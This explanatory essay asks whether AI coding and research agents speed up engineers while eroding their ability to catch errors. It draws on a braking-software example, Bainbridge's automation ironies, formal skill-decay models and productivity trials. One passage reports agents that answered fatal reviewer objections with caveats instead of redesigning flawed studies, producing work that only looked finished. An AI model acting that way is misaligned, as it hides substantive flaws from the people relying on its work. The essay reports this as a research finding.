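# Does AI-assisted engineering speed up experts without weakening their ability to catch errors?

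## How engineers catch errors, and how AI help could change that

In AI-assisted engineering, people hand part of the work, such as writing code, drafting tests or filling in analysis tables, to programs that run on large language models. The most capable of these programs, AI agents, work through a task over many steps with little human input, using tools such as a code editor or a test runner. People remain responsible for the result. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 242 software developers, and both those who use agents and those who do not agreed overwhelmingly that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. This responsibility prevents harm only if the developer can notice the mistake in time. A measured gain in speed does not show whether engineers who work with agents keep that ability.

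### A braking change, from requirement to approval

In an invented example, a car's brakes hold for one second after the driver releases the pedal on a hill, so that the car does not roll back. The maker wants a longer hold, so an engineer writes a new requirement: when all four wheel-speed sensors read zero, keep the brakes on for three seconds after the driver releases the pedal. A programmer changes the code, a tester writes tests, a colleague reviews the change, and a safety engineer approves it for release.

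The first error is in the code. The software's timer counts in steps of ten milliseconds, and the programmer types 3,000 instead of 300, so the brakes hold for thirty seconds instead of three. Any test that measures the hold time fails, and the programmer fixes the number in a minute. The second error is in the requirement. On ice, all four wheels can lock while the car is still sliding, and the sensors then read zero, as if the car had stopped. If the driver releases the pedal to get the steering back, the brakes stay on. The code follows the requirement exactly, so every test that the tester derives from the requirement passes.

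People get several chances to catch the ice problem:

- **Requirement.** The engineer can ask when a moving car has four stationary wheels. That question belongs to hazard analysis, the structured search for ways a system could cause harm.
- **Code.** The programmer may remember from earlier work on these sensors that zero means "not turning", which is different from "not moving".
- **Test.** The tester can add a slippery road to the list, though nothing in the requirement mentions one.
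- **Review.** The colleague can ask what the car would do on a real road, as well as whether the code matches the requirement.
- **Approval.** The safety engineer sees a folder of passed tests and has to think of the test that is missing from it.

Correcting the timer is a routine step because the method is known and the check is quick. Finding the ice problem is a judgement-heavy step because no ready check exists for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this property verifiability, meaning how much effort and resources it takes to validate a result. It treats mathematical proofs as easy to verify and open-ended research as hard. Most stages of the braking change include both routine and judgement-heavy steps.

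A quick check can also reward the wrong thing. In *Generation and Verification* (2026), Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues describe a coding assistant they built for the car supplier AUMOVIO, where engineers review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards before committing it. On an automatic checker for the programming language C, code from the best AI configuration broke 1.22 coding rules per function, compared with 2.45 for production code by AUMOVIO's engineers. The researchers declined to call the generated code safer. Their checker rewards a protective test inside every function, but experienced engineers often omit that test when they know another part of the program has already made it. The researchers also warn that if the programs that write and check the code come from the same model family, both can miss the same defect. In the braking case, if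 an agent wrote both the code and the tests from one faulty requirement, the code would pass every test.

### What agents do in late 2026, and where they need experts

Agents now do a large share of the routine steps. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers supervise the agents, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes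 de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a test that separates engineering from judgement. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credit for computing hardware to produce a paper fit for a top conference. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments, running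 hundreds of experiments and typesetting the papers. The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had started with hypotheses close to the original authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. AI reviewers of the drafts raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But they listed the fatal objections alongside numerous minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats where the study needed a new design. Similarly, a review of the braking change might list the ice problem as item 14 of 30, between a badly named variable and a missing comment, and someone would still have to recognize that it should stop the release.

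The study's sample of two papers is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they read. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which they disclose. However, a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures. The study is decent evidence of where agents needed expert judgement in mid-2026, but weak evidence of where they will need it a year later, because OpenAI's success rates rose so fast between March and October.

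### Bainbridge's argument

Leaving routine steps to agents and judgement to people works only as long as people stay good at judgement. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why they might not. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

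Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge's last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

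Some of Bainbridge's argument does not apply to engineering. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while someone reviewing braking software can usually rerun a test, ask a colleague or think about it overnight, and does not need manual control skills. The part about knowledge applies much better. Bainbridge drew on scattered studies and did not test the argument as a whole. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to AI agents, but is also a position paper. For engineers, the argument is therefore a hypothesis, and it combines several ideas that need to be separated.

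### Five ways error-catching can weaken

If the reviewer of the braking change misses the ice problem, one explanation is that the agent's report listed no safety issues and the reviewer accepted it. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means following an automated aid's wrong advice or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. This reviewer knows enough to find the fault and might well have found it without the report.

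A reviewer may miss errors because they have not followed the work. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come into the control room up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who opens a finished change across forty files has not had that time to get familiar with the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers grew mentally distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple issues.

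Deskilling happens more slowly. Some years ago the reviewer worked with wheel sensors every week, but has since left that work to agents and no longer thinks of locked wheels when reading the word "zero". A younger colleague may never have learned to make that connection, because an agent did the work through which engineers used to learn it. Bainbridge foresaw this in her own field, where former manual operators monitored the new automatic plants, "riding on their skills". If newer engineers don't form the skill, the gap can therefore stay hidden for years, until the people who learned the old way retire.

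A reviewer who knew about ice and was alert could still miss the error if they had thirty changes to approve before lunch. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term "span of control" for the number of agents that one expert can reliably oversee.

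| How error-catching weakens | A test that isolates it | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to the tool | Give reviewers similar changes with a correct AI verdict, a wrong one, and none | Reviewers record their own verdict before they see the tool's |
| Not having followed the work | Compare equally skilled reviewers, half of whom took part in the design | Involve the reviewer earlier, or allow time to rebuild the picture |
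| Losing a skill | Test experienced people without AI before and after a long period of use, alongside colleagues who did not use it | Regular work without the tool |
| Never forming a skill | Train newcomers with and without AI, then test both groups without it | Learners do a step themselves before they delegate it |
| Too much to check in too little time | Keep people and tool the same and vary the number of changes per hour | Fewer or smaller changes per reviewer |

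These tests cannot replace one another, because each can miss a problem that another would detect. Testing engineers without AI misses deference to the tool, since a reviewer who merely defers to it will do well unaided. Testing in a quiet laboratory misses overload, since an overloaded reviewer will do well there. A study of engineers with twenty years' experience does not show how people who started last year perform. The remedies are also specific to each problem. A monthly day without AI does not help someone with thirty changes to approve before lunch, and a lighter load does not help someone who never learned what a sensor reading of zero can mean.

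### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Researchers score these tests by the hit rate, which is the share of faulty items a person flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items the person flags. They use both because counting only the errors found would give a perfect score to a reviewer who rejects everything.

Suppose a reviewer reads 20 changes, 5 of them faulty and 15 sound. She flags 4 of the faulty ones and 3 of the sound ones, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 20%. After a year of working with an agent, she reads 20 comparable changes and flags 3 of the 5 faulty ones, a hit rate of 60%. If she now flags only 1 of the 15 sound changes (7%), she can still tell faulty from sound about as well as before but is more willing to accept changes. If she still flags 3 of the 15, she has become worse at telling them apart. The first pattern fits growing trust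 in the tool, and the second better fits a lost skill. A real study would need far more than five faulty changes, because with only five, a single miss moves the hit rate by 20 percentage points.

False alarms matter more when faults are rare, as they should be in braking software. If 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the same 80% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate give 8 hits and 198 false alarms, so about one warning in 26 is real. Colleagues may well stop listening to such a reviewer. Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many faults went unnoticed, so to compute a hit rate, researchers have to plant faults or wait for missed ones to surface.

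### The case that experts get better

The opposite hypothesis is that engineers who hand off routine steps spend the time they save on judgement and get better at it. OpenAI makes this case for its own staff in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. It says people still set priorities and judge results, while agents "give them more capacity to pursue promising ideas". This division of labour seemed to hold in the summer of 2026, when agents were working across the stages of research at OpenAI but rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

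Bainbridge's own paper cites evidence that automation can help. In one study, pilots reported planning less deeply with the autopilot on when conditions outside were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things. In a second study, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Bainbridge took this to mean that automatic help is most useful when the workload is high. Much engineering review is done under a high workload.

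Engineers can also learn from the tool. Ververs and colleagues studied four prominent early adopters of coding agents. The adopters had agents trace how unfamiliar code worked and build several rough versions of an idea, and they came away understanding more. In a two-week pilot with nine AUMOVIO developers, Zinovyeva and colleagues found that the tool for checking code got more votes for most-used tool than the tools for writing and editing code. Developers also ran it on code that people had written. The numbers are tiny and rely on the developers' own reports, but here AI added a check that did not exist before. In the braking case, an engineer could ask an agent for every situation in which all four wheels stand still while the car moves. A good agent would probably include ice, and the engineer would then know to consider it the next time.

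Much of the disagreement is about what routine work teaches. If typing out a timer and its tests teaches nothing about ice, an engineer loses nothing by giving it up. But Bainbridge's account of how operators learn suggests that the programmer who knew that zero means "not turning" probably learned that during dull work with the sensors. The disagreement is also about what engineers do with the hours saved, because the hypothesis holds only if they spend them on judgement. Infobae reports that two thirds of researchers at OpenAI ran four or more agents at once at peak times, so at least some of the saved time there goes into starting more work, all of which somebody then has to check.

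## What formal models predict about delegation and skill

Whether engineers lose anything by handing over routine work depends largely on how much that work teaches them and how fast they forget. In 2026 several groups of economists and computer scientists expressed assumptions about both as equations and worked out the consequences. These models help identify which quantities determine the outcome and are therefore worth measuring, but they are not evidence about engineers, because most of the numbers in them are invented. They cover losing a skill and never forming one, but mostly leave out reviewers who defer to a tool or have too much to check.

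### Output now against skill later

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker with one AI tool. If S is the worker's skill and u is the share of the work that goes to the AI, output is

p = (1 − u)S + (a + bS − cu)u

The term (1 − u)S is what the worker produces alone, and the bracket is the output per unit of delegated work. In the bracket, a is what the tool contributes regardless of who uses it, b is how much the worker's skill improves the AI-assisted work, and c makes each additional unit of delegation less useful than the last. For example, a is high for an agent that writes standard code equally well for anyone, and b is high for an agent whose braking code is only as good as the engineer's description of the hazards.

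Skill drifts towards the worker's potential multiplied by (1 − u), because only work without the AI counts as practice. That level ranges from full potential for someone who delegates nothing to zero for someone who delegates everything. In most of their examples, Caosun and Aral set the drift rate at 0.3 per year, so half of any gap between current skill and that level closes in about 2.3 years.

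With invented values of 1 for potential, a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and c = 0.3, a fully skilled worker without AI produces 1. If the worker delegates half the work to the AI, output on the first day is 0.5 × 1 + (0.5 + 0.8 − 0.15) × 0.5 = 1.075, a gain of 7.5%. But skill then drifts down to 0.5, and with the same tool and division of work, output falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.15) × 0.5 = 0.625. At a drift of 0.3 per year, the initial gain is gone after about seven months.

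### Why a manager who foresees the loss may still accept it

Hardly anyone who foresaw that decline would choose to delegate half the work. Doing so is better than working without AI only for someone who discounts the future at more than five times the drift rate, which here means more than 150% a year.

If a better tool raises a to 0.9 and nothing else changes, output starts at 1.275, stays above 1 for a little over three years, and ends at 0.825. Caosun and Aral discount future output at 33% a year for a manager who expects to hold the post for three years, and at 10% for a worker who plans a ten-year career. The weighted average of present and future output is then 1.06 for the manager and 0.94 for the worker. The manager therefore adopts the tool knowing exactly what will happen, and the worker would have been better off if nobody had adopted it. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation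 trap.

They prove that workers who set their own AI use, and who value skill only for the output it brings, cannot fall into the trap, because they could always have chosen no AI. These workers may still end up with lower output than before, having judged the early gains worth it. The trap requires a decision-maker with different interests, such as a manager with a shorter horizon or a firm that ignores what skill is worth to the worker elsewhere. Drivers, who are not in the model, are in a similar position to that worker because they depend on a braking engineer's judgement but have no say in how much the engineer delegates.

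Holding AI use constant at 50% exaggerates the damage. In the full model, the manager adjusts AI use as skill changes, and the long-run shortfall is usually small. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager with a three-year horizon settles on 26% AI use, while a worker with a ten-year horizon would choose 14%. The worker's skill ends at 0.75 instead of 0.86. Warnings about skill loss do not help in this model because everyone in it already expects the loss.

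The outcome can also differ sharply between colleagues. If b is low enough, the tool helps weak workers more than strong ones, so weak workers delegate more, lose skill and then delegate even more. In one simulation with a potential of 5, workers who start with a skill below about 1.67 see it fall to zero, while those who start above that level reach their full potential.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the April version of the model, which Caosun and Aral have since revised, to a firm with junior and senior staff. In this version, juniors become seniors only by practising on work that the tool does not yet cover, and that work shrinks as the tool improves. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until it runs short of seniors in 2032, and by 2035 it loses only 1.5% of its task output. The dates depend on how fast AI absorbs expert knowledge, which nobody has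 measured. The order of events is more believable than the dates, and it matches Bainbridge's worry about plants that ran for a time on the skills of former manual operators.

### A better checker can leave a weaker reserve

In Caosun and Aral's model, skill means productivity, which may or may not include noticing errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model error-catching itself. In their model, an organization has trained people and an automated checker, and both provide evidence about whether a piece of work is faulty. The checker is occasionally unavailable, perhaps because the service is down or the work has moved outside what the checker covers.

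They measure both people and the checker with the sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime"), which psychologists use to combine the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one number. Suppose a reviewer feels some level of suspicion about every change. For sound changes, suspicion follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For faulty changes, the curve has the same shape but is centred on a higher value, d′. The reviewer flags any change whose suspicion level exceeds a threshold t, so the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes above t, and the hit rate is the share of faulty changes above t.

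Let z(x) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the curve below it. Then z(false-alarm rate) = −t and z(hit rate) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The reviewer who flagged 80% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones had a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. If she flags 60% of faulty changes and 7% of sound ones after her year with an agent, her d′ is 1.73, which shows no loss of ability. If she flags 60% of faulty changes but still flags 20% of sound ones, her d′ falls to 1.10, which does show a loss.

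When two sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the total is 0.25 for what people see without special training, plus the contributions of trained skill and the checker. The organization pays for practice, training, and the harm from errors it misses. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, Gan and Gan computed the cheapest policy for three checkers.

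| Checker | Checker's d′² | Trained skill that the organization keeps (d′²) | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker leaves few errors for people to catch. If their trained skill is 0.48, raising it by one unit lets them catch about ten more errors in every hundred alongside the weakest checker, but only about 0.2 more alongside the best. The same increase would let them catch about 16 more in every hundred during a failure, but a failure follows a working period only 3% of the time. The organization therefore stops paying for routine practice and keeps only a little cheap training.

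Carelessness does not explain this result, because the organization with the best checker bears the full harm of every error it misses. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. That could be a reasonable tradeoff for an office application but a bad one for brakes. In Gan and Gan's model, requiring that people always be able to catch at least half of the errors on their own would raise the costs of the organization with the best checker by about 15%. It would add nothing to the costs of the other two, which already meet that standard.

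The result depends on skill and the checker being substitutes. Gan and Gan prove that they are whenever the false-alarm rate exceeds about 2.3%, or whenever the working checker and untrained people together catch at least half of the errors. The result also depends on the reviewer and the checker making errors independently. If both start from the same faulty requirement, they miss the same errors, and their squared d′ values can't simply be added. In the braking example, the checker would run normally and still miss the ice problem. Gan and Gan's reserve protects against a failure only once people recognize it, although they suggest retesting the checker on fresh cases to reveal silent failures.

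### Why retraining after a failure comes too late

The organization with the best checker recovers fairly quickly in the simulation because its training takes effect in the next period. Training a safety engineer probably takes longer. Gan and Gan also consider a slower case, where an organization needs a skill of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets nothing from new training until four periods after the failure. If it starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 for its next three decisions. To keep at least 1 for all three decisions, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372, or 37% more than it needs.

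In general, the starting stock of skill must equal the required skill divided by the share that survives each period, with one division for each period of waiting after the first. The stock needed rises quickly as forgetting gets faster. At a loss of 20% per period, the same organization would need to start with 1.95.

Engineers can often postpone a release until the checker works again or borrow an expert from another team, and checking by hand during the interruption may rebuild skill. They can also flag more changes. If the organization with the best checker accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%, with no additional skill. However, this adds work on sound changes when checking is already slow.

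### Models with milder or different results

Gan and Gan's argument holds only if people contribute something while the checker works. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) assume instead that involving workers who are less skilled than the AI lowers output today, because the AI alone would do better. But involving them also builds skill that the firm needs when the AI fails, so a firm may choose to keep them engaged despite the lost output.

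Singh and colleagues separate two kinds of AI progress: capability, meaning how good the output is when the system works, and reliability, meaning how often it works. If workers cannot leave, greater capability does not change how much the firm engages them, while greater reliability can reduce it but not increase it. Greater reliability also makes skill harder to maintain. At the learning and forgetting rates in the paper's plots, a worker needs to be involved in 57% of the work to maintain their skill when the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% when it fails 5% of the time.

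If workers can change employers, firms compete for them by offering jobs that build skill. Among workers below the AI's level, engagement can then shift from the least skilled towards the most skilled, so competition for staff might protect some expertise. But we can learn little from the model about the experts who matter most for safety, because Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at or above the AI's level keeps their skill whatever they do.

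*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who don't plan ahead. They delegate more when the AI has been doing better than they do, and less when it has been doing worse. This produces two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation. With the model's default values, a person who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI reaches full skill if they initially delegate less than a third of the work, and loses all skill if they delegate more. A better AI shifts the boundary between these outcomes so that more people end up without skill.

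The tipping point disappears if the share of work someone delegates does not depend on their recent results. Under the default values, someone who always delegates a quarter of their work settles at a skill of 0.6, whatever their starting skill. That is below full skill, but a bad month cannot start a decline towards zero.

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) prove in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* that more AI never lowers output if skill is fixed and the AI is fully reliable. In their model, people put in effort until more is no longer worth the trouble. Suppose a person stops at 10 units of input, with 4 from skill, 3 from the AI and 3 from effort. If the AI's share rises to 5, effort drops to 1 and output stays the same. If it rises to 8, effort drops to zero and output goes up.

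If skill depends on effort, more AI can lower output in the long run. Aouad and colleagues show that this happens when AI use slows learning by a larger proportion than it raises output, and people also forget fast enough. If people forget slowly, almost everyone still reaches the top skill level and the long-run loss disappears. Aouad and colleagues expect trouble with advanced or newly learned skills, such as using a new programming library, and little with foundational ones. The ability to spot hazards that an engineer develops over twenty years might belong in either group.

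They also find that output can fall without any loss of skill, a problem that remedies for lost skill would not fix. This can happen when the AI sometimes fails and people must decide how hard to work before they know whether it has. A tool that performs better when it works can then lead people to prepare too little for when it fails.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Small changes to the invented decay rates can reverse the conclusions. In the example with the better tool, the worker with the ten-year horizon loses only if half of a skill gap closes in less than about 4.4 years. If skill fades more slowly, both the worker and the manager gain. In Gan and Gan's retraining example, a loss of 2% per period instead of 10% cuts the necessary starting stock from 1.372 to 1.06, and they do not say whether a period is a week or a year. Neither model can therefore predict when a loss would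 occur for engineers or how large it would be.

A second assumption, that people learn nothing from AI-assisted work, is probably too harsh. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites research on programmers and students in which those who delegated their work entirely lost conceptual understanding, while certain ways of working with the AI preserved learning. Caosun and Aral's equations can easily include this by assuming that reviewing a piece of AI work teaches some fraction of what doing it would teach. In the example with the weaker tool, that fraction must reach about 83% for long-run output to match what people would produce without AI. With the better tool, 39% is enough. The dispute about what routine work teaches is partly about the size of this fraction, which an experiment could estimate.

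Huang and Vishnoi tried a variant of their model in which people learn from the AI's output. The low-skill outcome improves but does not disappear, and skill there stays below the AI's own level. A reviewer who learned everything from the tool would struggle to find its mistakes. By contrast, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills, but it leaves open whether generative AI has a similar effect. Teachers could insist that pupils understand the work, which a busy engineering team may not do.

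Treating skill as one number hides ways in which experts may improve. Caosun and Aral concede that an engineer who delegates coding may become slower at writing C but better at designing systems or judging AI output. If those gains last, the engineer could benefit overall even where their equations show a loss. Huang and Vishnoi still find two stable outcomes when they model people with two skills, but both skills serve the same task. Gan and Gan's approach suits engineering better because it measures each kind of error separately, so a team could find that it can still spot coding faults but can no longer spot missing hazards.

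### What would refute each model

The theorems follow from their assumptions, so data can only show that the assumptions do not describe a given group of people. The following observations would show that they do not describe engineers.

| Model | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Caosun and Aral | A company assigns engineers at random to heavy or light AI use, and years later both groups do equally well without AI |
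| Catrinescu | Juniors who practise only on work that AI covers still learn to do the work it does not cover |
| Gan and Gan | Teams with a better checker practise less, but still catch as many errors without it as they did before |
| Singh and colleagues | Engineers who are better than the AI lose skill when they leave the work to it |
| Huang and Vishnoi | People who start with very different skill and AI use, and are free to choose how much they delegate, all end up at the same level |
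| Aouad and colleagues | People put in less effort with AI, but skills that normally fade fast hold steady |

Some outcomes would refute only part of a model. Caosun and Aral suggest randomly giving some managers short-term bonuses and others multi-year targets. Where long-run losses are likely, their model predicts that managers with short-term bonuses will adopt more AI and their staff will lose more skill. If that does not happen, AI may still erode skill, but managers' impatience does not make the loss worse.

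Gan and Gan propose giving a checker to teams in random order, testing people without it at intervals, and separately randomizing who gets extra training. If performance without the checker declined and the training prevented that decline, the result would support their account of lost practice. Like Singh and colleagues, they cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found fewer growths after AI became routine than before. That study cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

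Such a test has to be large. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the standard error of a team's d′² is about 0.8 with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, but the organization with the intermediate checker would lose only about 0.37 in one period without practice. A company that ran a test of that size every period could therefore lose 15% of its trained skill each period without seeing a clear change from one test to the next.

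## Experiments on whether experts get faster

The formal models weigh a later loss of skill against an immediate gain in output. Researchers have tested for that gain in randomized trials, where chance determines which people use AI or which tasks it is used for. The results conflict on whether there is a gain at all. One trial found that AI slowed down experts working on their own projects in early 2025, although they believed it was speeding them up.

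### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

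Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer requested. Because they defined the tasks before the draw, they could not make AI look better by splitting one task into three.

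The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance, which Becker and colleagues corrected for using the developers' forecasts.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the saving had been 20%. At that rate, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 1 hour 36 minutes with it, but the measured average was equivalent to about 2 hours 23 minutes. The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were fairly good at judging which tasks would be long, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times in both groups. Outside experts' forecasts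 were less accurate, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, though they warn that the trial was too small to test them separately. One is familiarity with the task. AI slowed the developers more on tasks they rated themselves expert at, and they found it most useful on unfamiliar work. One developer, who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change), estimated that a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI.

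The projects also depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer knew that a certain line had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case, but found it very hard to convey this kind of knowledge to the model. Another example is the programmer in the braking example remembering that a sensor reading of zero means "not turning".

The AI tools were also unreliable, especially in large and complicated code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again by hand. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed the delay could have stopped. The fifth suspected cause is the developers' optimism, which may have kept them using it.

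Checking the AI's output for errors explains part of the slowdown, but not all of it. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and in the labelled recordings developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Without that work, tasks with AI would still have taken about 8% longer than tasks without it (1.19 × 0.91 = 1.08).

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the developers were slower because they were inexperienced with the tool. Becker and colleagues could not determine whether developers were trading speed for ease. Some found working with AI less tiring, and a less tired engineer might notice more in the next review, but the trial did not measure that.

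### The 2026 follow-up and the missing developers

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, as more developers were turning to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

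METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing. An example with invented numbers shows how this works:

1. **All developers take part.** Of 100 developers, AI saves 50 of them 10% of their time and the other 50 of them 40%. The average saving is 25%.
2. **Some refuse.** Participants must do about half of their tasks without AI, which costs the second group more. If 30 of that group decline, the average among the 70 who remain is 19%.
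3. **The others withhold tasks.** Suppose the 40% consists of a 10% saving on half of the tasks and a 70% saving on the other half. If these developers hold back half of their 70% tasks, their measured saving drops to 30%, and the overall average drops to 16%.

The coin flip makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

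Unfinished tasks can hide more of the speedup from AI. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers give up on the tasks that are slowest without AI, the completed tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% figure may therefore somewhat overstate the slowdown across all of these developers' work.

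But developers stay away because of the gain they expect, and in the first trial AI slowed them down when they had expected a gain. If their expectations were unrelated to the real gain, refusals would make the experiment smaller without biasing it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found some sign that expectations were now related to real gains. AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, 5% on other tasks, and 6% overall. This evidence is weak because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly for the larger difference it produced and did not estimate the uncertainty. TFD also estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the data was missing and that the missing half had high gains, but it deliberately chose values that favoured a large saving.

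Agents also make time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. These errors could make the estimate too high or too low. AI slowed developers down in early 2025 and was probably speeding up similar developers by late 2025, but METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Trials that found larger gains

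*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses much larger trials, which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company ran as part of their ordinary business. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access to GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and so a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan.

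If working hours and task size stay the same, 26% more tasks means about 21% less time per task. But these trials counted pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a developer submits for review. Becker and colleagues object that developers with AI may split the same work into more pull requests.

Google avoided that problem by giving 96 of its developers the same realistic C++ task. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers with three AI features, including code completion and a chat, were about 21% faster on average. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for developers' proficiency and familiarity with the task. Senior developers appeared to gain more than juniors, the opposite of the pattern at the three companies.

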